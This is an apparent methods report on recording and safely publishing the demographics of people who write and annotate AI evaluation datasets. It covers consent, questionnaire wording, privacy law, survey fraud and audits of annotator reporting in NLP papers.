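Next, they trained a model to recognise the five most active writers from the text alone. It did well on CommonsenseQA, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1, but poorly on MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 writers.

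Finally, they tested models on questions by writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, they did this with five different groups of five writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar writers had just written harder questions. They took the most active writers one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of each writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose quickly for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points, which would be hard to explain if the questions were just difficult. The model dates from 2018 and is far weaker than current ones, so the effects may differ in size for newer models.

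This supports recording a code for each writer and the number of items each one wrote, as the hypothetical team did when it noted that ten people had produced 230 of its 500 prompts. Anyone who trains a model on part of a dataset also needs the codes to avoid putting the same writer's items in both the training and test sets. None of this evidence involved demographics. Researchers can study whether people of different ages or countries write different prompts by using datasets such as PRISM that link people's survey answers to their conversations with chatbots.

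### How much demographics explain

Several teams have tried to predict an annotator's answers from a few facts about that person's background, and the facts helped very little.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how much of the variation in ratings could be explained by personal characteristics in ten datasets. The results ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%, with the highest figure coming from a dataset that also recorded attitudes and behaviour. In POPQUORN, personal characteristics explained 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings. By comparison, characteristics of the same broad kinds explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they had voted in the 2012 presidential election.

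The texts themselves explained much more than the people did, at about 29% of the variation in the offensiveness ratings. That leaves roughly two thirds unexplained. Hu and Collier suggest that personality, moral beliefs and lived experience may account for some of it. Their method also ignores combinations of characteristics, such as ethnicity with gender, which mattered in DICES. (Homan and colleagues report higher figures for DICES, between 27% and 30%, but these include the effect of the collection phase or the severity of the conversation, so they are not comparable.)

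*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict a person's toxicity ratings. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The researchers used 111,780 ratings from 5,002 Americans to compare three models. The first learned only from each person's past ratings. The second also received the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, one at a time. The third was the same as the second, except that the researchers had randomly shuffled people between groups.

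For women, the three models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100, so the real groups were no more useful than the random ones. No difference in the study was statistically significant. But the models already had each person's ratings, which may have made group membership redundant. The comments also covered toxicity in general rather than attacks on the groups studied. Orlikowski and colleagues say that their results do not refute the usefulness of demographics.

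A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), removed the first of these objections by testing models on people who were not in the training data. It combined five datasets, including parts of POPQUORN and DICES, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. When the test included people from the training data, a model given their age, gender, race and education did somewhat better than one given only the text. A model given an identity code instead of the demographics did better still. For new people, the demographics added almost nothing. The earlier gain had come mainly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, which identified them individually.

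I find this fairly convincing for those four characteristics and for ratings of tone and safety. It is much weaker evidence about residence or language, which the model did not receive. Hu and Collier's figures are also inconclusive on those two. Personal characteristics explained 9.1% of the variation in an irony dataset with annotators from five countries, but only 0.5% and 1.7% in two datasets with volunteers from 87 countries, where much of the personal information was missing.

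### Why a weak predictor can still change a score

Predicting one person's answer is a different problem from predicting a panel's label. Suppose two groups of equal size judge a conversation, and 45% of people in group A would call it unsafe, compared with 60% in group B.

Without knowing a person's group, the best guess at their answer is always "unsafe", which is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the group raises this to only 57.5%. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share answering yes, or 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249 here. Each group's share differs from the overall share by 0.075, so group membership accounts for 0.075² = 0.0056 of that variance, or 2.3%. This is close to what Hu and Collier found for POPQUORN.

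A majority vote magnifies the gap:

| | Annotators all from group A | Annotators all from group B |
|---|---|---|
| One person says "unsafe" | 45% | 60% |
| A majority of 5 says "unsafe" | 41% | 68% |
| A majority of 101 says "unsafe" | 16% | 98% |

If a test had 100 conversations like this one, each labeled by a different panel of five, the team would expect to label 41 unsafe if the annotators came from group A and 68 if they came from group B. The choice of group could change a chatbot's score considerably, even though group membership is a weak predictor of any one annotator's judgment.

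The example assumes a real gap between the groups, in the same direction each time. If group A were stricter on half the conversations and group B on the other half, many labels would change but the overall count might not. If the gap came from three unusual people in a group of twelve, a new sample could reverse it. Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis raises this problem for POPQUORN. A team that plans to compare groups therefore needs enough people in each. Aroyo and colleagues used few categories for this reason, aiming for about ten people in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, though even ten is a small sample.

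### Characteristics by type of test

For any test, the team should record each contributor's role, their proficiency in the test's language, and a code linking them to their items. The table lists what to add. The rows on reading, offence, safety and politeness are based partly on the studies above, while the others are based mainly on judgement about which facts about a contributor could change an item.

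| Type of test | Prompt writers | Validators and annotators | Usually safe to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, code or logic | Country of residence, if there are word problems | Relevant qualification | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion |
| Reading comprehension | First language, education | First language, education | Religion |
| Professional knowledge | Occupation, years and country of practice | The same, plus experience as a patient or client if the test covers how advice comes across | Ethnicity, unless items deal with it |
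| Offensive or hateful language | First language and dialect, membership of the groups that items mention | Age, gender, ethnicity, membership of targeted groups, experience of abuse, attitudes to the topic | Education |
| Chatbot safety | Country of residence, experience of the harms they write about | Country of residence, age, gender and ethnicity (so that readers can combine them), safety training | Education, if groups are small |
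| Compliance with a written policy | Familiarity with the policy | Training in the policy | Most demographics, if annotators agree closely |
| Politeness and tone | First language, country of residence, age | The same, plus education | Religion |
| Local custom or everyday advice | Country and region of residence, where they grew up, first language, experience of the custom | The same | Income, unless prompts involve spending |

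Lived experience needs its own question, such as "Have you ever been the target of abuse online?" Country of residence can hide relevant differences between contributors. A validator who moved from Lagos to Canada at six and one who moved last year would both give Canada as their country of residence, but only the second is likely to know from adult life what people in Lagos do with a neighbour's pot.

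Judged against the last row, the hypothetical record is incomplete because the team knew where its 40 prompt writers lived but not where they had grown up. Leaving out ethnicity is also debatable, since customs around food and mourning can differ between ethnic groups in the same Nigerian city. First language partly substitutes for ethnicity, but not for the six writers whose first language was English.

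## Collecting the information and publishing it safely

The team behind the 500-prompt test set could still ask its writers about their ethnicity and where they grew up, but it would have been easier to ask in March. Some writers may have left the panel, and none of the writers agreed to questions about ethnicity. Starting early also leaves time for ethics approval, as McMillan-Major and Bender point out.

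### Consent and timing

Contributors should know before they accept the work what the team will ask about them and what it will do with the answers. Díaz and colleagues suggest disclosing how the team will store, package and possibly publish sensitive information. They also ask whether annotators can withdraw their data later. For the test of everyday advice, a notice could read:

> After your first ten prompts, we will ask about your age, gender, languages, ethnicity and where you have lived. You can skip any question without affecting your pay. We will use a code to connect your answers to your prompts so that we can compare groups. Only two researchers can see that connection. We will publish totals for the whole group. You can ask us to remove your answers until 1 March 2027, when we will delete the connection.

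The notice mentions comparing groups because teams can easily contradict themselves about this. In the worked example by Díaz and colleagues, an imaginary team tells annotators that it wants demographics to study disagreement between groups, but also that it has taken steps to stop anyone linking responses to demographics. The team can't compare groups without that link. Presumably it plans to use the link internally and remove it before release, in which case it should say so in the notice.

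Someone may be willing to write prompts but not to disclose their ethnicity, so the demographic questionnaire needs its own consent box. Consent to publishing totals doesn't cover publishing each person's answers beside their prompts.

Asking demographic questions before the task lets a team fill quotas, but it can show people which answers will get them in. If the team waits until the very end, it misses anyone who has left. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), two groups of four annotators spent ten weeks labelling news-site comments for qualities such as respect and moral outrage. An anonymous demographic survey at the end received seven responses. The abstract also lists seven raters, so the eighth person may have dropped out. A reasonable compromise is to ask only the questions needed for recruitment at the start, and the rest after the first paid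 batch.

### Wording the questions

An open question lets people describe themselves, but the team then has to sort the answers, and an unusual description can identify the person who wrote it. Answers from a fixed list are easier to count, but the list won't fit everyone. In a survey of just seven people by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, respondents chose "not listed" for three of the eleven characteristics. A list that allows several choices and ends with "another, in your own words" usually combines the advantages of both formats.

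"Prefer not to say" needs its own code, separate from those for "not listed", "don't know" and a skipped question. If the software stores them all as blanks, the team can't distinguish people who declined to answer from people whose answer wasn't on the list.

Some categories don't travel well between countries:

- **Ethnicity:** "Black" would put nearly every writer in Nigeria in one category and hide the difference between Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa writers. "Asian" suggests South Asian to many British readers and East Asian to many Americans.
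- **Caste:** in India, a team could ask for the official grouping (such as Scheduled Castes or Other Backward Classes) or for the name of a person's community. The community name probably reveals more about local custom, but it also identifies people more easily.
- **Education:** "college" usually means university in the United States, but in Britain it often means a course taken before university.

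A team that needs to compare education across countries can ask contributors for their local qualifications and map them to the levels in UNESCO's International Standard Classification of Education. It should keep the original answers in case the mapping is wrong.

| Topic | Question | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | Where do you live now, and where did you spend most of your childhood? | Country list, then region |
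| Language | Which language or languages did you learn first? | List, several choices allowed |
| Ethnicity | Which of these describe you? | A separate list for each country, several choices allowed |
| Education | What is your highest qualification? | Local names of qualifications |
| Age | Which age band are you in? | The bands the team intends to publish |

Every question should also offer "another" where it makes sense, and "prefer not to say".

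### A code for each contributor

The team should give each contributor a random code and keep two files, one with the codes and prompts and one with the codes and questionnaire answers. A third file, the key, connects codes to names or platform accounts. Deleting the key protects contributors, but it also prevents the team from finding and removing a particular person's answers.

The code should not be the contributor's platform ID. Prolific identifies participants to researchers by a unique ID, and if two teams published the same ID, anyone could combine that person's data from both datasets.

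Publishing the random codes with the prompts lets readers see that ten people wrote 230 of the 500. It also lets them group all the prompts by the same person. A prompt about a father's death may not identify its writer, but her other prompts might mention her church and her street. Someone on the team should therefore read each writer's prompts together before release.

### Out-of-date and false answers

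A platform profile can be out of date. Someone who chose "18–29" when she signed up may now be 32, and a student may have graduated and moved abroad. Asking again catches some of these errors. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, a study of six recruitment platforms, excluded 56 of the 1,829 people who completed it (about 3%) because their stated age did not match their birth year. Some of these mismatches were probably typing errors, and the check would miss anyone who lied consistently in both answers.

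People have a reason to lie when an answer decides whether they get paid work. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) reports four Mechanical Turk studies in which a substantial number of participants misrepresented their demographics or other characteristics to qualify. BioEdge describes a randomised survey of 2,275 people about flu vaccination, in which up to 23% lied about their eligibility when offered payment.

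The problem is worst for rare groups. Suppose 1,000 people answer a screening question, everyone who qualifies says so, and 3% of the others falsely claim to qualify.

| Share of the pool that qualifies | Truly eligible | Falsely eligible | False share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| 2% | 20 | 29 | 59% |

Surveys shared through open links can attract mostly fraudulent responses. *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* describes a health study whose team judged 3,177 of 3,561 screening responses fraudulent in 2022 and 2023. During the first, online-only phase, 31 of 879 responses were eligible. After the team switched to offline local outreach, 147 of 228 were eligible. *Flagged for Fraud* describes a survey of American adults with ovarian cancer that drew 576 responses within seven hours of being promoted on social media. In 271 of these, the respondent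 claimed to be eligible, and the researchers found all 271 fraudulent or suspicious.

A team can reduce the incentive by not announcing whom it wants. It could ask a panel about languages in an ordinary paid survey and later invite those who mentioned Twi. It could also include a short task in Twi, which is harder to fake than a ticked box.

Shared accounts are harder to detect. If someone lends an account to a cousin, the profile describes the wrong person, even if the owner answered every question truthfully. Prolific says it checks new members' identity documents against a live video selfie and looks for people with several accounts. A check at sign-up can't show who is using the account months later. Duplicate IP addresses are weak evidence, because people in one household or dormitory may share an address.

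### AI-generated responses

AI can make a demographic record wrong in two ways. An automated agent that completes a questionnaire has no demographics, so whatever it enters is false. And if a woman in Lagos describes herself accurately but has a chatbot write her prompts, the record will attribute the chatbot's depiction of Lagos to her.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured chatbot help directly by comparing the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

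The estimate may be too high for Prolific as a whole because all 408 participants used ChatGPT at least weekly, but it may also be too low because the study didn't count help from other chatbots. The rate is probably above 1% for prompt writing, since chatbot help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks.

This concentration matters in a small test set because the ten most active writers in the hypothetical project wrote 23 prompts each on average, so one of them could produce nearly 5% of the test with a chatbot. Researchers are unlikely to catch this when deciding whether to pay for submissions. In studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision, and the researchers running those studies had approved all 60.

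AI use can be far more common on other platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used AI, based on copying, pasting and other signs, but they could not confirm it. These figures count people suspected of using AI for at least one open-ended answer, so they are not comparable with a share of submissions.

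Xu and Malkin also tried two ways to prevent AI use. They asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI and found no sign of its use, but use was already so low that the request may not have been the reason. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

Estimates for fully automated agents also conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,200 respondents recruited from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less elsewhere, and most looked more like traditional bots than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Gordon works for Prolific and that the study used Prolific's own detection tool. In testing, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and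 all 124 completed by people.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found more cause for concern. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may be inattentive humans, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. Both studies are preprints. For now, a contributor record should at least name the platform, the dates and any checks for AI, because "recruited online" can describe both samples with almost no AI responses and samples where they are a serious problem.

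### Legal limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers teams established in the EU, even if all their contributors live in Nigeria. Article 9(1) prohibits processing "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs" or trade union membership. The prohibition also applies to genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

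Article 9(2) lists exceptions. Under point (a), a team may process such data if the person has given explicit consent for specified purposes, unless EU or national law rules that out. Point (j) covers research and statistics but requires safeguards for the people concerned and a basis in EU or national law, so approval from a university ethics board is not enough by itself.

Of the characteristics in a data statement, Article 9 of the GDPR clearly covers ethnicity and disordered speech, which is health data. It does not list age, gender, education or first language, but the ordinary rules for personal data still apply to them. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled (in case C-184/20) that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a listed characteristic indirectly. A record that someone lives in Ghana and grew up speaking Twi may therefore also be covered, because it comes close to stating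 ethnic origin. Article 9 does not mention caste, but a cautious team would treat it like ethnicity.

Other countries define sensitive data differently. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 includes a person's sex, which would matter to a team with ten writers in Kenya.

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data with names replaced by codes is still personal data if someone could use additional information to connect it to a person. Totals that identify nobody fall outside the regulation, which makes them more practical to publish than individual records. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, but a team can't recall a file that strangers have downloaded. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so teams should check the current text.

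### When a vendor holds the data

A vendor may know every contributor's age and ethnicity while the dataset's makers receive only prompts and contributor codes. In 2025, the Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement (case C-413/23 P), in which an EU banking authority sent coded comments to a consulting firm and kept the key. The Court ruled that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient. It depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify anyone. A dataset team without the key might therefore hold no personal data, unless the prompts themselves identify their writers.

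Leaving individual demographic answers with the vendor protects contributors but makes the demographic profile harder to produce. The vendor may have collected the information only for recruitment, without permission to publish even a summary. The team should therefore agree with the vendor on the questions, the consent notice and the tables it will receive before recruitment starts. After validation, the team can send the vendor the codes of contributors whose prompts were kept and ask for totals for only those contributors. The team should state in the published record that the vendor supplied the totals and that the team has not seen individual answers.

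If the vendor refuses, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend estimating demographics from studies of a relevant larger population rather than guessing from people's names. An estimate for all of a vendor's workers may not accurately describe the 40 who took this job, so it needs a clear label.

### Sixty people in sixty cells

Suppose a dataset has 60 contributors, and its makers publish a table that cross-tabulates them by five countries, three gender categories and four age bands. The table has 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 cells, or one person per cell on average.

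If contributors fell into the cells at random, each person would have a (59/60)⁵⁹ chance of being alone in a cell, or about 37%. About 22 of the 60 people would be alone. Real groups are less even, so the people who stand out tend to belong to minorities. The part of the table for the 12 contributors in Ghana might look like this:

| Ghana | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–59 | 60 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
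| Women | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Men | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-binary people | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three contributors are each the only person in the dataset with their combination of country, gender and age. Suppose one of them is a 63-year-old man whose niece in Accra knows he took part. If the dataset lists those three details beside each contributor code, she can find his code and read everything he wrote without any special software. If the dataset also lists religion, she can learn his religion too.

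Cells with more than one person can also reveal personal information. If a dataset includes only two men aged 18–29 and both reported the same religion, anyone who knows that one of them took part learns his religion without knowing which code is his.

### What each remedy costs an auditor

The main remedies all take something away from an auditor, meaning anyone outside the team who wants to check a claim about the contributors.

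| Remedy | Applied to the 60 people | Remaining risk | Cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals per characteristic | 12 totals: 5 countries, 3 genders, 4 age bands | Rare answers, and answers that everyone shares | Cannot see combinations, such as whether all the older people live in one country |
| Merged bands | 2 regions, 3 genders and 2 age bands give 12 cells, with 5 people each on average | Small gender groups | Cannot see differences within a region or band |
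| Minimum cell size of 5 | Almost every cell in the full table disappears | Readers may recover hidden counts by subtraction | Loses the smallest groups, which may be the reason for the audit |
| Controlled access | Approved people see the full table under an agreement | A leak or misuse by an approved person | Has to wait, and depends on the team for permission |

It is easy to overlook that readers can work out a hidden number by subtraction. If the team reports 12 contributors in Ghana, including 6 women and 5 men, readers can tell that one contributor is non-binary even if the team hides that number. The team would have to hide a second number too, or report gender only for all five countries together.

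For most evaluation datasets, a sensible choice is to publish totals for each role and one combined table for the claim that matters most. If the makers claim to include older women from every country, they could publish the number of women above and below 45 in each country, provided the cells are large enough. They can offer the full table under controlled access. This is slightly more detail than recommended by McMillan-Major and Bender, who prefer information about the whole dataset and ranges for small groups.

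### A published group of seven

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues published totals for all eleven characteristics in their survey of annotators, including sexual orientation, income, religion and political views. They did not combine characteristics or attach them to individual labels. Even so, 19 of the 31 totals cover only one or two people. The annotators had also met weekly in their groups, so a colleague could guess far more from the tables than a stranger.

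Totals can disclose information about a group's members even when no cell is small. In one survey, all seven respondents lived alone and in the same metropolitan area, so anyone who knows that a person answered the survey knows both facts about them.

But the tables also show that six of the seven respondents called themselves liberal and that the seventh declined to answer. Users of the dataset need to know this, because it probably matters more than anything else in the profile for labels such as "moral outrage" on comments that are often about politics. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues list the lack of people at or to the right of the political centre as a limitation.

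A safer version could keep that total, give age as a range, name only the country, and leave out household size and income, which are hard to connect to the labels. Whether to report sexual orientation is harder to decide because some of the comments attacked gay people, but with seven respondents the team could reasonably withhold it and say so. Quotations from annotators need the same review, since a remark about someone's background can identify them even when the demographics are published only as totals.

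### Why practitioners don't collect or publish it

For *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 people in the United States who work on language datasets and held a focus group with five. They asked about diversity and bias in general, so the answers only suggest why teams do not publish contributor profiles. Almost all (96%) thought that the demographic background of people who work on data can affect a dataset, so doubt about this effect doesn't seem to be the main reason.

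One reason is that some people don't consider it their job. Of the 47, 17 said that social demographics and cultural nuances were not applicable to their roles. The engineer who receives the finished data and the manager who deals with the vendor may each leave the work to the other, so a project should name one person to do it before recruitment starts.

Cost is another obstacle. A focus group participant said that companies look first for the most data at the lowest price. But asking the questions is cheap. If the 48 contributors to the hypothetical test set were each paid 15 dollars an hour for a two-minute questionnaire, the total would be 24 dollars. Translation, legal advice and ethics review cost much more, but a team can reuse much of that work in its next project.

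A language engineer in the focus group worried that identifying biases could damage an organisation's reputation. The fear is reasonable. A team that reports that none of its validators had lived in Nigeria, Ghana or Kenya invites criticism it could have avoided by staying silent. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers report all relevant details for every annotation task. If publication venues enforced this, such disclosures would be routine and honest teams would risk less by making them.

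Finally, practitioners often receive data that someone else has collected. They may be unable to contact the contributors, but they can still write, "We have no information about who wrote or labelled these items."

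## Checking whether the information is reported

Papers that rely on human annotators rarely give the annotators' age, gender or country of origin. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (June 2026), the largest of the audits described here, Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for this information in 2,667 annotation tasks. They found age for 0.8% of the tasks from 2018–2021 and 7.3% of those from 2022–2025. They found country of residence and education more often, but accepted weaker evidence for both.

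### How the largest audit worked

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main ACL venues for 34 terms, such as "annotator", "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". The search found 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained human annotation that they could code. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read each paper in full and fill in a form with 26 categories for every annotation task.

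The form's definition of annotators includes people who write new text, so it can cover prompt writers. About 11% of the tasks involved writing or rewriting text, but the audit has no separate demographic rates for these tasks.

To test the model, 12 people coded 41 papers by hand, with at least two coders per paper, and then settled their disagreements. Before they settled them, two coders of the same paper gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning that coders always agree and 0 meaning that they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.585 between coders and 0.606 between the model and the settled answers.

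That comparison slightly overstates the model's performance, because settled answers contain fewer mistakes than one coder's first attempt. The model matched the coders' first attempts 74.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.602. The hand-coded papers were probably also easier than average, because the team picked 61 and then dropped those where coders could not agree on the number of tasks and those with more than three difficult tasks.

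Using a model is attractive because it costs less per task. Hand coding 72 tasks cost about 6,300 euros, or 88 euros each, while the model's run cost 8,300 euros, or about 3 euros per task.

### What the rates rest on

The table gives the number of tasks for which the model found each characteristic. The last two columns show how much testing supports each rate. The paper does not report the counts in those columns, but they can be calculated from the agreement rates and alphas it gives for the 64 tasks on which the team compared the model's answers with the settled human answers.

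| Characteristic | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | Test: model and people both found it | Test: only one of them found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 (0.8%) | 138 (7.3%) | 7 | 2 |
| Gender | 8 (1.0%) | 157 (8.3%) | 8 | 2 |
| Country of origin | 4 (0.5%) | 56 (2.9%) | 2 | 2 |
| Country of residence | 91 (11.9%) | 280 (14.7%) | 5 | 7 |
| Education | 170 (22.2%) | 894 (47.0%) | 25 or 26 | 13 |
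| Political orientation | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 |

The rates for age and gender are the most trustworthy. The model could record age or gender only if a paper gave actual values, such as an average age or the number of women, so "we recruited adults" did not count. Reporting rose from about one task in a hundred to about one in thirteen, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

The model may have missed some cases, but even if it missed one in five, the true figure for age in 2022–2025 would be only about 9%. It can't have produced many false positives, at least in the earlier period, when it found age reported for only six tasks.

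For country of origin, the test contained too few positive cases to measure how well the model finds them. For political orientation it contained none, so the perfect agreement there shows only that the model produced no false positives.

The model had instructions to accept even indirect references to country of residence, such as a mention of faculty at an American university. A paper also counts if it restricts a crowdwork task to people in one country. Even with this low standard, the increase from 11.9% to 14.7% is small enough to be due to chance.

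The education figures need the most caution. Whenever the model rated annotators' expertise as high, it also had to record their education as reported. A paper that mentions "two expert linguists" therefore counts as reporting education, even if it doesn't specify their degrees.

The model rated expertise as high for 147 tasks in the first period and 708 in the second. If it always followed the rule, only 23 of the education cases in the first period (3.0% of all tasks) and 186 in the second (9.8%) came from other tasks. Some papers that used experts will also have stated their degrees, so the real rate for 2022–2025 is between 9.8% and 47.0%.

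The apparent improvement is just as uncertain. The reporting rate for education rose by 24.8 percentage points, while the share of tasks with highly expert annotators rose by 18.0, so up to about three quarters of the increase may reflect greater use of experts. The expertise ratings are also unreliable, since two human coders agreed on them only 52.1% of the time.

The form has no category for ethnicity, religion, disability or income, so the audit can't show how often papers report them. It does show that many papers omit even the number of annotators, which was missing for 31.6% of tasks in 2022–2025, down from 50.5% in 2018–2021.

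Finally, a keyword search favours papers that draw attention to their annotators. To measure this effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 involved human annotation. Where reporting rates differed significantly between the two samples, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, and the largest gaps were 16 points in one direction and 18 in the other. Neither sample had consistently higher rates, but the researchers warn that those from the keyword sample may be too high for ACL papers in general. Such an overestimate would partly offset any cases that the model missed.

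### Did the ACL checklist help?

The ACL conferences introduced their Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022, and one of its questions concerns annotators' basic demographics. To test whether reporting improved, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score, which is the number of applicable details reported divided by the number that apply. They then fitted this model to the scores:

score = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × after + *d* × (year × after)

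Here "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 on. The coefficient *c* measures any jump when the checklist arrived, and *d* measures any change in the yearly rate of improvement.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, made a small jump in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. They suggest that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, partly because the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021.

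The slowdown is only weak evidence that the checklist failed. The comparison assumes that the trend from 2018 to 2021 would otherwise have continued in a straight line, but a score with a maximum of 1 has to level off. The conferences also adopted the checklist at different times, while they were changing their reviewing system. Results for individual conferences could instead mean that the checklist made reporting more uniform, since ACL and NAACL started well below EMNLP, caught up by about 2022 and then levelled off along with it.

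The bigger problem for contributor demographics is that they seldom count towards the score. Age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation count only for tasks on subjective or social language, such as hate speech or humour, and only 21.5% of the papers deal with such topics. Reporting age and gender would raise the score by 2/21, or almost 10 percentage points, for a subjective task where all 21 details apply, but would not change it for a task on summarising news articles.

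The score could therefore flatten while reporting of age and gender rose severalfold. The checklist may have contributed to that rise, but the published rates for individual characteristics are given for two four-year periods, so they can't show whether the increase began in 2022.

### New datasets have better records than model evaluations

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also compared tasks by purpose. Building a test set counts as creating a resource, while asking people to rate a chatbot's answers counts as evaluating a model. Throughout 2018–2025, papers that created resources reported more than those that evaluated models, which more often left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year.

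They suspect that some authors annotated their own model evaluations without saying so. They do not give demographic rates by purpose, so the gap might be larger or smaller for age and gender.

The difference between the people who wrote the prompts and the people who graded the answers matters for any score that depends on human ratings. The paper that introduced the test may fully describe the prompt writers but not the graders, who should be described in each later paper that uses the test.

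### Thirty popular question-answering benchmarks

Most of the tasks in that audit are unrelated to well-known tests of language models. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) examined 30 such tests in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*. In September 2024, they selected the 20 most cited question-answering and reading-comprehension benchmarks with active leaderboards on the site Papers with Code, then added the ten others that appeared most often in reports on leading language models. Most of the 30 date from 2021 or earlier.

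Kraft coded every paper, and each was coded a second time by one of 12 outside coders. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.78.

People had written the items for 20 of the benchmarks, though not always the same kinds of people:

- **Crowdworkers** wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles for SQuAD.
- **Biomedical experts** wrote BioASQ-QA, whose paper names their research fields and the types of institution where they worked.
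- **The researchers** wrote TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

The questions in BoolQ and Natural Questions came from Google searches, and people then supplied the answers. The question writers cannot be profiled, because they were members of the public who did not know they were writing test questions.

Half of the benchmarks used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Fifteen of the 30 papers gave at least one criterion for choosing annotators. Of the 29 papers whose benchmarks involved human annotators, 12 reported at least one characteristic that Kraft and colleagues count as demographic. A paper can appear in more than one row below.

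| What the paper reported | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| **Selection criteria** | |
| None | 15 |
| Performance on the task | 6 |
| Expertise in the subject | 4 |
| Availability, for example as a colleague | 3 |
| Other | 3 |
| **Demographics** | |
| None | 17 |
| Area of expertise | 5 |
| Country of recruitment | 3 |
| Education | 3 |
| Country of origin | 1 |
| Age, gender or ethnicity | 0 |
| Other | 2 |

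This report does not count area of expertise as a demographic characteristic. When it is excluded, at most nine of the 29 papers reported any demographics. The four papers that specified a country or region all listed the United States, Canada or North America in general.

Kraft and colleagues write that neither set of coders found any mention of age, gender or ethnicity, although their table of the outside coders' answers lists one mention of age. Either result fits the larger audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, which found that 0.8% of papers from 2018–2021 gave age. At that rate, a group of 29 papers would most likely include none that did.

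All but one of the benchmarks were only in English, yet just 12 of the 30 papers stated the language. Two thirds of the papers used the words "diverse" or "diversity", but always to describe things like topics or vocabulary, never people.

### What the questions contain

Kraft and colleagues then matched the people and places mentioned in the questions and answers of 20 of the datasets to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and looked up their gender, occupation, religion and location. Some datasets already included links to Wikipedia. For the others, the researchers used a program that predicts which entry a name refers to. For instance, the program finds the entry for Bielefeld and its coordinates from the question "Where is the city of Bielefeld?"

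Men far outnumbered women in the benchmarks built on Wikipedia. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, contained few names, so the researchers also counted gendered words and found "he", "man" or "his" in 179 questions and "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in 49. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data. In BoolQ, 56% of the locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom.

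Kraft and colleagues say they could not test whether these results are connected to the contributors, because too few papers describe them. A connection is possible, since the few papers that named the contributors' country all placed them in North America. No paper gave the contributors' gender, so there was no way to check whether benchmarks with more women writers mention more women.

The source material could also explain much of the pattern. Passages for DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in text, came largely from summaries of American football games and history articles. A team made up entirely of women would have written questions about men from the same summaries, because the curators' choice of passages determined whom the questions were about.

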